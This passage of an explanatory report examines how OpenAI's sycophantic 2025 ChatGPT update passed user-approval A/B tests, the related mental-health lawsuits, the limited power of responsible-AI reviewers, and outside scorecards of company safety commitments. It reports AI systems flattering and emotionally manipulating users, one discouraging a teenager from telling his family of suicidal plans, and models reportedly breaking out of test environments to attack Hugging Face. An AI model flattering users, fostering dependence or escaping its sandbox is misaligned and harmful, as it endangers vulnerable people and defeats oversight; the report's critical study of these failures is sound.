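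But the previous version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback removed the flattery that people were mocking but left a milder form in place for hundreds of millions of users.

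### Why an A/B test can choose the worse version

A/B tests work well when a company can count the thing it wants. An online shop that wants more completed purchases can try two checkout pages and count the purchases on each. A company testing an AI assistant wants the assistant to give good advice but counts users' approval, and people often ask for advice because they cannot judge the answer themselves.

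Suppose a company gives version A of an assistant to 10,000 people and version B to another 10,000, and each person rates one reply. In each group, 500 people describe a dangerous plan, such as stopping a prescribed medicine. Version A warns 400 of them, version B warns only 250, and both encourage the rest. Of the people who are warned, 40 percent like the reply, compared with 80 percent of those who are encouraged. Of the other 9,500 people in each group, 70 percent like version A and 72 percent like version B, which is slightly more charming.

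| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| People who liked the reply | 6,890 | 7,140 |
| People with a dangerous plan | 500 | 500 |
| Warnings given to them (not measured) | 400 | 250 |

Version B wins by 2.5 percentage points, too large a margin to be due to chance. The 150 extra people who got no warning add to that lead, accounting for 60 of version B's 250 extra likes. A larger test would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice. If the company gave version B to 100 million people with similar questions, 1.5 million more of them would get no warning.

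In OpenAI's case, the A/B test was also a poor check on the training because both relied on users' approval. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it again in the test. A measure that didn't depend on users' approval, such as doctors' ratings of medical answers, would have been more likely to expose the problem.

Rare harms are hard to detect even when a company looks for them. OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test group of 10,000 would contain about seven such people, and if a new version doubled that to 14, the difference could easily be due to chance.

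### Return visits as a measure of success

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told The New York Times that tracking how often people used ChatGPT was controversial inside OpenAI in early 2023. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. Four employees said HH had stood out in the A/B test partly because people were more likely to return to it each day. OpenAI's own account is less specific, listing "usage patterns" among the things such tests measure.

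OpenAI had also relied on users' choices before the April update. According to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. One person who worked on the model called the effect on daily users a "wow" bump. OpenAI kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

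In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, but did pay attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, arguing that people return to a useful product. That is reasonable for someone who uses ChatGPT to write spreadsheets, but return visits also rise when a lonely person becomes dependent on it, and OpenAI cannot tell the two apart from that figure alone.

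OpenAI had some evidence of this problem before the April launch. With researchers at MIT, it had surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. OpenAI's safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team, some colleagues thought the study was too weak, and the idea lapsed for months.

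Competition kept OpenAI focused on usage after the rollback. In October 2025 Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had contributed to the problem in April. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing. ChatGPT still missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

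### Deaths and lawsuits

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In one of the best-known cases, Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions.

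Raine died two weeks before the April update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. His parents' lawsuit concerns GPT-4o more generally. After they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In court it denied causing his death, arguing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its protections.

Many more cases followed. In October, eight state attorneys general filed suits citing sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated people to get them to use ChatGPT more (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families and users, announced three suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. California's attorney general sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims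 (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

OpenAI says nobody yet knows to what extent chatbots cause such crises, or whether the people affected would have become ill anyway. The uncertainty is real, since any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are seriously ill. But OpenAI could still have tested too carelessly, even if it did not know how large the risk was.

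### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on experts' impressions or indirect measurements "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and, in some cases, to let volunteers try models early. These sensible changes deal directly with what went wrong. But OpenAI did not say how strong an expert's doubt must be to stop a release, so executives kept a good deal of discretion.

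The product did improve. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August and reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent on prompts designed to provoke them. In October it published new tests for emotional reliance and mental health. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could still miss harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

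Many users disliked the change. Some said GPT-5 was cold and they had lost a friend, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Fortune reported that OpenAI later let people choose a friendlier style and took their wish for GPT-4o's warmth into account in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company had found a safer setting and then had a commercial reason to partly reverse it. Executives also released GPT-5.2 in December although some employees objected and wanted more time to improve it, but the Journal did not report that their concerns were about safety.

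### Sycophancy in 2026

The best recent evidence casts some doubt on the idea that the market rewards ever more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and others to no chatbot.

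The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for a person's first inclination than against it, but it still brought people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together. This was probably because it also gave them useful information and they allowed for its bias. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect without reversing it. People also found that version less useful and enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again.

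Conlon and Schwardmann then sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, so sycophancy is still normal in AI assistants. The results showed no upward trend over time.

An earlier experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues seems to show the opposite. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers more highly than those of a model that challenged them. Both results can be right if people like moderate agreement but dislike too much of it. Companies would then have little reason either to build another HH or to remove the flattery that remains. Neither experiment followed anyone through months of intimate conversation, where the worst reported harm occurred.

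### The case for learning from users

OpenAI's laboratory tests missed the fault in April, which the public then found in a weekend. The main argument for gradual release is that some faults appear only in real use, and Microsoft's executives had used it to defend Bing Chat. OpenAI wrote that it had only recently seen how many people asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A longer private review might have added more maths and coding tests without revealing how common this use was.

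User ratings are also a useful check on the developers' taste. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a few experts in San Francisco may not know what a nurse in Manila needs from an assistant. If OpenAI ignored ratings altogether, it could easily build a model that lectures people or refuses reasonable requests.

The argument is weaker for faults that users enjoy. People complained about HH because its flattery was ridiculous, but they had complained much less about the milder version from March. A user who believes ChatGPT's flattery has no reason to press thumbs-down. To find such cases, a company has to look for signs of harm in the conversations themselves, with proper privacy protection, and ask users later how the advice turned out.

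OpenAI also released the update quickly, going from a small test to all users in two days. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Some warnings from real use had already arrived. In March, Altman and other leaders had received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but OpenAI was not then searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

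## How much power do responsible-AI teams have over a launch?

The experts who thought OpenAI's April 2025 update felt slightly off could raise the concern but not block the release. Most people who do responsible-AI work at technology companies seem to be in a similar position. They test products, report problems and ask for changes, while product managers or executives decide what to do. Some companies have made these reviews mandatory, which gives reviewers more leverage, but someone whose job is to ship the product usually still makes the final decision.

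The evidence comes mainly from interviews. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford policy brief, draws on interviews with 25 practitioners, including employees, academics and consultants, and on observations at industry workshops and training programmes. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023, 18 of whom worked at companies with at least 80,000 employees.

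Such interviews help explain how reviewers lose arguments, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Ahlawat and colleagues also kept the companies anonymous. They did their interviews during heavy layoffs, which probably made some accounts gloomier.

### Persuasion in place of authority

Ali and colleagues call responsible-AI workers "ethics entrepreneurs", because they promote changes they have no authority to order. They have to persuade engineers and product managers one team at a time. A former member of one ethics team told Ahlawat and colleagues that the team had managers, engineers and designers, "but we didn't have a product". It had to find product teams willing to work with it.

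Ethics staff have much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. A measurement rarely interferes with anyone's work, but a fix may remove a feature or delay a launch. One team added a fairness measure to its company's A/B testing system, where engineers could see it beside the business figures, but getting people to act on it was a separate struggle.

Responsible-AI teams and product teams face different standards of proof. Ali and colleagues found that a recommendation that might lower engagement needed irrefutable numbers to support it, although ethics and fairness are hard to quantify. A product manager can forecast next quarter's growth, while a reviewer is often warning about a harm that has not happened yet.

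Reviewers use arguments that product teams already accept. They say that a change will improve the product, prevent a scandal or meet a legal requirement. The legal argument works best. One participant in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues said that a single lawyer citing a regulation could override any amount of disagreement from executives. Problems that fit none of these arguments tend to go unaddressed. If a fairness fix carried no legal risk and clearly hurt the product, a manager said, there was "virtually no way" to get it done.

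Not all reviewers want a veto. Several told Ahlawat and colleagues that product managers should make the final choice, because they also have to consider cost and usefulness. This is reasonable, since someone who is accountable only for harm has little reason to approve anything risky. But this arrangement works only if product managers accept that the decision is theirs.

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-management roles in several countries. The managers said they mostly upheld standards that senior leaders had set, although other employees often see them as gatekeepers. Some, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with ethical questions. A product could therefore ship while the reviewers and the product manager each believed the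 other was responsible.

The managers also had little to gain from waiting. One said that promotions were "very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 77 percent of respondents said it was unclear what responsibility looked like, and only 14 percent had done any adversarial testing. These figures are only a loose guide to the big AI companies, because a fifth of respondents worked in information technology and many may only have used AI tools in their jobs.

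### Reviews that start late

Ali and colleagues found that ethics reviews often began only when a product was ready for launch, so any serious objection meant changing course just before a deadline. Product managers then saw the reviewers as the people holding everything up.

A late start also limits what reviewers can ask for, since collecting better training data may take months, while a list of blocked words takes days. One engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues about focusing on fixes that a team could apply at the very end, because product teams rarely thought about responsible AI sooner. Such quick fixes can go wrong, as when one company introduced a blocklist before public demonstrations of some major products and it broke other internal systems.

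Some teams also lacked basic information. One product manager said that colleagues sometimes kept release dates secret. An ethics team in the same study had no access to a test version that matched the real product, so it had to write programs to collect the product's answers from outside.

An applied scientist described joining a high-priority project three months before launch. They were told to do their best, but also told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined guidelines and release procedures, but these evidently did not guarantee that anyone would act on the findings.

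People working on generative AI also told Ahlawat and colleagues that some of the problems that dominated the news after a release had been known beforehand, so Bing Chat was probably not a unique case. Some interviewees defended early release, though, particularly when a company clearly labels the product experimental.

### Reorganisations and personal risk

People who rely on persuasion need colleagues who trust them and tell them what is planned. Ali and colleagues found that frequent reorganisations broke up these relationships. A new manager may not know what the previous one promised.

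Companies can also eliminate these teams, as Microsoft did with its ethics and society team. Several people in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues lost their jobs shortly before the study began or after their interviews. One company laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked someone else to continue part of the work as a volunteer. A team whose budget depends on the goodwill of a few executives will probably hesitate to oppose their favourite product.

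Objecting is risky for individuals too. One worker told Ali and colleagues that being very loud about slowing development was "a risky thing to do" because the process had no place for it. The risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes emotional and moral fatigue among people who do this work, with heavier strain on women and members of racial minorities whose teams implicitly expected them to speak up for inclusion. The incentives also discourage objecting, because a delayed launch is much easier to notice than the harm the delay prevented.

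### Ethics suppression and ethics washing

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, a June 2026 preprint, combines several of these problems into one concept and applies it to Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. It uses "ethics suppression" to mean that ethical oversight formally exists but has little practical effect on decisions. The term does not imply censorship or hostility to ethics.

A company engages in ethics washing when it adopts ethical language or committees mainly to look responsible, without really changing what it does. An ethics board that never sees a product would be an example. Suppression differs in that the commitment may be sincere and the review team may be real, but the team loses influence as pressure to launch increases. Cutting the team's time to examine each product from a month to two days would be closer to suppression.

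The preprint gives five mechanisms:

- **Reduced escalation capacity:** reviewers can advise but cannot effectively challenge a decision.
- **Temporal compression:** faster development leaves less time for tests and discussion.
- **Strategic prioritisation:** leaders put speed and technological progress ahead of ethical concerns.
- **Organisational fragmentation:** engineering, legal, policy, security and product teams share the responsibility, so nobody is clearly accountable.
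- **Institutional visibility without operational authority:** the company publicises its ethics work, but the people doing it have little say.

The first two match what the interview studies found, and the fourth resembles the confusion among product managers. The fifth nearly repeats the definition, so it does little to explain why suppression happens.

The preprint builds a theory from public documents and press reports. It cannot show how common ethics suppression is, because a company had to have had a documented controversy or internal dispute to be included. Finding tension at all four companies was therefore almost inevitable. The preprint also has no comparison group of companies under less competitive pressure, so it is hard to tell whether competition caused the problem.

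The preprint's cases vary in strength. It acknowledges that conflict at Microsoft is less visible, although the cuts to the ethics and society team are a clear example. Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, one of the preprint's main examples, happened two years before ChatGPT came out, so the race that followed ChatGPT cannot explain it. The concept still helps in deciding what to ask a company. The preprint recommends that anyone assessing a company's oversight check who can veto a launch and whom the reviewers report to.

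### Staff who objected in public

Public disputes provide the names, dates and company replies that anonymous interviews leave out. But people who speak publicly are unusual, and some have grievances.

Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In November 2020 Google managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for doing so and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google did not meet them. Google ended her employment immediately, on 2 December. It said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* calls her departure a dismissal, which matches her account.

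Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, wrote that the paper ignored relevant research and that its authors had submitted it for internal review one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks. Sundar Pichai later apologised that the episode had led some employees to question their place at the company. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. The original dispute was about a research paper, not a launch, so it is better evidence of the personal risk in criticising a company's technology than of how Google reviewed products.

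In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described the Bing test in India, refused to sign and expected to give up about $1.7 million. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such terms. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

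Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned that month. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
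- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial, and mentioned that staff already had an anonymous hotline. A hotline is useful, but it doesn't meet the request for a route to someone outside the company. Agreements not to criticise an employer also distort the public record, because they silence the people most likely to know when leaders have overruled a review.

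Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week of each other in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not describe a particular launch. Anthropic thanked him and noted that he had not been its head of safety. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company reasons to exploit what people confide in the chatbot. OpenAI had said that advertising would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would keep conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig's objection was more clearly about commercial pressure than Sharma's, but we can learn little from either resignation about how a release review works.

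### The security warnings at OpenAI

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (September 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further protections. Some months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

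The newspaper saw the messages, so the account does not rest only on the employees' memories. It is less certain that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. But the executives' answer is unusually direct evidence that a release date outweighed a safety concern.

A longer Chinese account of the same report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), includes OpenAI's reply. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took every security report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He acknowledged that it needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some development. His reply, as reported, did not address what the executives had told the two employees. Staff said Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions.

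Outsiders sometimes got a similar reception. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron found a way into OpenAI's systems in July, and Stuckey belittled their efforts in a shared chat channel. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites five people who said that staff had raised concerns about weak protection of the company's technology even before ChatGPT. Staff took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. OpenAI replied that it invested heavily in security, that its recent actions showed its security programme was working, and that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled code repositories.

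OpenAI eventually responded in August 2026 by moving a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. The employees who had pushed for better security had an easier case to make than most ethics staff, because leaked secrets cost a company money. If they struggled for years to be heard, someone arguing for fairness to a small group of users would presumably have found it even harder.

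### Reviewers who gained authority

Some teams have become more powerful. Ahlawat and colleagues describe reviews that were optional at first, when ethics staff went from team to team asking people to take part, and that became compulsory once senior leaders supported them. At the companies with the most developed systems, the review was an expected part of every release, like privacy and security checks. Product teams had to submit documents on risks and test results. Senior leaders sometimes read these closely enough to suspect that a team had picked only its best data, and reviewers could require essential changes before release.

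Reviewers also won some compromises. One ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive requests and answers in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team considered the feature a selling point and refused, but it agreed to stricter limits elsewhere in the system. During a crisis, reviewers could get much more. Some of the tools they built in a hurry, such as one for recognising sensitive content, later led to permanent projects.

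These examples fit a wider trend. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. The earlier studies mostly described volunteers improvising. Those from 2023 onwards more often found specialised jobs, compulsory checklists and risk thresholds that a tool had to meet before deployment. For some employees, good documentation counted towards their performance targets.

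Yet more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies often gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. A company can add a compulsory review and still give the reviewers too little time. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they might have had some reason to be kind to industry, but they still called the lack of organisational support perhaps the most salient challenge. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence that companies have added procedures than that the procedures made products safer.

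The survey by Smith and colleagues suggests that written rules may help. Respondents whose employers had a policy on generative AI had 14 times the odds of doing adversarial testing. The increase in probability is smaller. If 5 percent of people without a policy did such testing, 14 times the odds would mean that about 42 percent of people with one did. The policy may not be the cause, since careful companies may be more likely both to write policies and to run tests. Published principles were also associated with more safety work, perhaps because they give a cautious manager something to cite in an argument.

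Warnings can occasionally stop a launch. 凤凰网 reported that in late September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns. But by then the attack on Hugging Face had made the company's testing a public issue.

### Successful reviews that nobody hears about

The public record probably makes reviewers look weaker than they are. When a reviewer persuades a team to fix a fault before launch, no user complains and no journalist writes about it. Companies rarely publish such cases because they would have to describe the faulty version. Ahlawat and colleagues found that even inside a company, the harm a change averted is hard to evaluate, which makes it harder for an ethics team to defend its budget.

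News coverage could make reviewers seem much less influential than they are. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company's reviewers report 100 serious problems in a year. Product teams fix 90 of them before launch, and two of the remaining 10 end up in the news. The public hears about those two ignored warnings but none of the 90 that led to fixes.

A high success rate could also be misleading. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff often narrowed their requests in advance because they knew what a product team would reject. If the same reviewers had found 300 serious problems but reported only the 100 they thought they could win, and the company had fixed 90, their success rate would have been 90 percent even though the company had fixed only 30 percent of the problems they found. If Meta's child-safety team had been more timid, New Mexico's lawyers would have found no emails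 recording its concerns.

Companies could answer much of this question by publishing how many launches their reviewers examined, delayed or changed, and how often leaders went ahead against the reviewers' advice. They would also have to count the problems that reviewers recorded but did not pursue.

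## Do companies do what they promised?

Outsiders rarely see a release review, but they can compare a company's promises with what it has published. Three projects have scored large AI companies this way, and their results for the same firm differ widely, largely because they counted different things. OpenAI showed evidence of meeting more than 80 percent of its 2023 promises to the White House. Another group of researchers looked for 100 facts about its main model and found that it had disclosed only 35. In the third project, a panel of experts gave it a C for safety.

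### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. The three-page text does not say how much testing or research is enough, so the researchers split its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting a passage of the text. They looked for evidence in each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 and ignored news reports and leaks.

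In the seventh commitment, on research into the risks AI poses to society, companies promise to empower trust and safety teams, advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children. Each of these four promises is a separate indicator. To pass the first, a company had to name a trust and safety team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, partly because they had built trust and safety assessments into their pre-launch checks. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI failed, which fits what responsible-AI staff have told interviewers about their lack of authority.

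The indicator on children is less convincing. Meta passed because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child sexual abuse. In 2024, the last year the study covered, Meta's safety staff were also arguing with product leaders about romantic chatbots for teenagers. Their emails were not yet public, but Meta would have passed anyway, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when the company was also doing something that contradicted it.

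On average, companies met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, 25 of the 30 (83.3 percent), followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple met the fewest, four (13.3 percent). Part of the gap may be because Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had had at least 15 months.

A zero in this study means only that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. This limitation is most obvious in the scores for the security of model weights, the numbers a model has learned in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Signatories promised to store the weights securely, limit who could access them and watch for insiders who might leak them. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 companies, including Apple and Meta, got zero. Apple probably has controls that it does not describe publicly,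 and the commitment did not require it to describe them.

The 17 percent average also depends on how one company, the data firm Palantir, is scored. The study's headline figure counts Palantir as zero for weight security, but its detailed results list full marks. With full marks, the average would be about 23 percent. Both figures are low, but neither is much evidence of how well companies protect their models.

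The score for the sixth commitment is probably the study's best measure of whether companies kept their promises, because they had promised to publish information and a company that said nothing had failed to do so. The commitment covers seven items, including a model's limitations, its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. The average score was 64 percent, and only Anthropic reported all seven items. Amazon, Google and Meta did not adequately report adversarial testing. Microsoft reported it but fell short on safety evaluations, which only five of the 16 companies covered.

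Some of the other scores are too generous. Signatories promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images. Companies whose models don't produce sound or images were automatically given the points for this promise. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way.

The scoring also involved a fair amount of judgement. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed in 76 percent of cases before discussing the rest. That is not very high for yes-or-no questions, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

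The study also has no baseline. A company could earn points for work it would have done without any promise, and the researchers' searches went back to the start of 2023, half a year before the first companies signed. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. These firms may take safety more seriously than the others, but they also have more staff to write policies and reports.

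Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success and require regular public reports. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Other companies could easily copy this, but such a page gives only the company's own view of its progress. The 2026 White House Accord, a newer set of voluntary commitments, at least provides for outside auditors.

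### How much of the fall in transparency is real?

The second project is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other American universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. Two researchers scored each indicator and agreed 89 percent of the time. Two of the paper's authors had also worked on the White House study, which used similar methods.

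The index shows how far a company lets outsiders check what it says about itself. A low score does not necessarily mean the company broke a promise, because most companies never promised to publish their data sources or how much energy they use in training.

Companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025, and Meta's fell from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented this as a general decline, while noting that the criteria had changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the rest from old ones. Some became stricter. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point with any clear description of several things its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for.

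The companies changed too. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5 points and pulled the overall figure down. A fairer comparison uses the nine companies that appear in both editions:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine companies in both editions | about 55 | 49 | about −6 |

Roughly two thirds of the headline fall therefore disappears when the same companies are compared. The remaining average fall of six points combines the effects of stricter indicators and real changes in behaviour, and the changes varied widely between companies. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. The other seven fell; according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14 and the rest fewer than ten each.

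Some of the decline is real, because companies stopped publishing some facts. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. Meta disclosed that it trained an earlier model on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4, it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use but not the number of chips, and it did not publish a technical report.

Meta's 29-point fall is probably mostly real. Amazon and Google faced the same new indicators and lost two and six points, so stricter questions are unlikely to explain a loss that large. Meta also prepared its own report for both editions, so a change in how the researchers gathered information cannot explain it either. The comparison is weaker for Mistral, which prepared its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, when the researchers had to search for the information themselves. Companies that prepare their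 own reports tend to score much higher.

Companies also became less willing to take part. Of those the researchers approached, 74 percent agreed to submit a report in 2024, but 30 percent did in 2025. Apple and Microsoft were among those that declined. One company, which the researchers did not name, said its team was too busy.

Companies made some progress on model weights, with eight of the 13 now disclosing measures against theft. Wan and colleagues think the index prompted some of these disclosures. The index and the White House study covered different companies and asked somewhat different questions, so their figures are not directly comparable. But if companies could describe their security when asked, some of those that scored zero in the White House study probably had measures they hadn't disclosed.

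Companies are much more secretive about training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. Google told the researchers that the figure could help competitors work out its methods. Anthropic gave the same short explanation, that the information was proprietary, for 27 of the 100 indicators. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) argues that companies already know their compute figures and could publish them at once. Ritchie points out that Sam Altman recently said OpenAI wanted to be "extremely transparent", and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the public deserves to know what is going on.

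### Grades from a panel of worried experts

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is broader, with 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected the evidence. Seven reviewers then gave each of the nine companies a letter grade in the areas they knew about, choosing for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area and then averaged the areas.

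Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The remaining three (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) failed. The reviewers were especially critical of plans for controlling future systems that might exceed human abilities, and gave no company better than a D+ in that area. They also criticized four of the leading companies for weakening their pause pledges.

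The institute used news reports and records of harm as well as company documents. Starting with this edition, it also considered how companies respond to serious incidents, including lawsuits over suicides. A company with excellent documents can therefore still get a poor grade. Meta received a D− for current harms, although the White House study had given it the point for protecting children.

Secrecy was a problem here too, and the institute concedes that it often cannot tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It left out spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely publish it, whereas Wang and colleagues scored the same lack of disclosure as zero. A survey provided some of the missing information, but only five of the nine companies answered. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the index began.

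Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share the concerns about catastrophic AI risk that the institute campaigns on. These views affect what the index rewards. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company could reasonably reject that ban and still test its products carefully. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

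The institute publishes its evidence, and none of this makes that evidence wrong. But the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the panel agreed on a C or averaged an A with an F. The companies' ranking is probably more informative than their letter grades, because a strict panel would lower every company's grade. Small changes in grades between editions mean little, since this edition added two indicators and a new reviewer.

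Mistral, which came last, also disputes the ranking. It told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Mistral argues that businesses using these models can add the safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. The objection has some force, because one indicator is whether a company stops users from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which it can hardly do once the weights are public.

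But openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's result. Alibaba and DeepSeek also release open-weight models, and both scored higher. Mistral could publish a full safety framework or answer a survey without changing how it releases its models. It also did badly in the Transparency Index, where developers of open models tend to do better than others. However, the researchers scored Mistral on a model with closed weights.

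The three projects rated the companies in this report's scope as follows:

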